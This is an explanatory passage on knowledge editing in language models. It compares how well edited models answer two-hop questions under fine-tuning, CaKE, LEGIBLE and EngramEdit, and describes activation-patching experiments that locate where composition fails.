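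| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original facts) | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

CaKE adds practice questions that require reasoning with the new fact, but it did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. With both methods, the models learned the fact itself almost perfectly. In 25% to 56% of their errors, the models answered with the new bridge entity, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

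To locate the problem, Shi replaced the vector at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of [person]" with the one the original model produces for the input "Japan". For Qwen2.5 edited with the earlier methods, this raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup still worked, so these models weren't just repeating a stored final answer. Fine-tuning had trained them to output "Japan" without changing the representation that the second lookup uses.

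LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, trains that representation directly. If h is the edited model's vector for the phrase and e is the original model's vector for "Japan", both taken from the same layer, it adds the loss

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Another term keeps the vectors for a few other people's countries where they were. The training includes no two-hop questions, so the correct answers are good evidence that the model combines the new fact with one it already had. They don't show that models learn facts in this form from ordinary text, because the method puts the bridge entity where the second lookup needs it. The edits also disrupt other facts. After editing, Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 66% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation for other people or things, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

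Some models keep part of their knowledge in a separate memory that they look up using short sequences of words from the text. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed facts by editing only this memory. On multi-hop questions from *MQuAKE*, it reached nearly three times the accuracy of the best competing method, but the model wrote out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, this kind of edit can be a poor test of composition. For example, if a researcher changed the capital of Texas in the entries for "Texas", a question that mentions only Dallas would not retrieve those entries. Unless the model first wrote "Texas", it would give the old capital even if it composed its answer.
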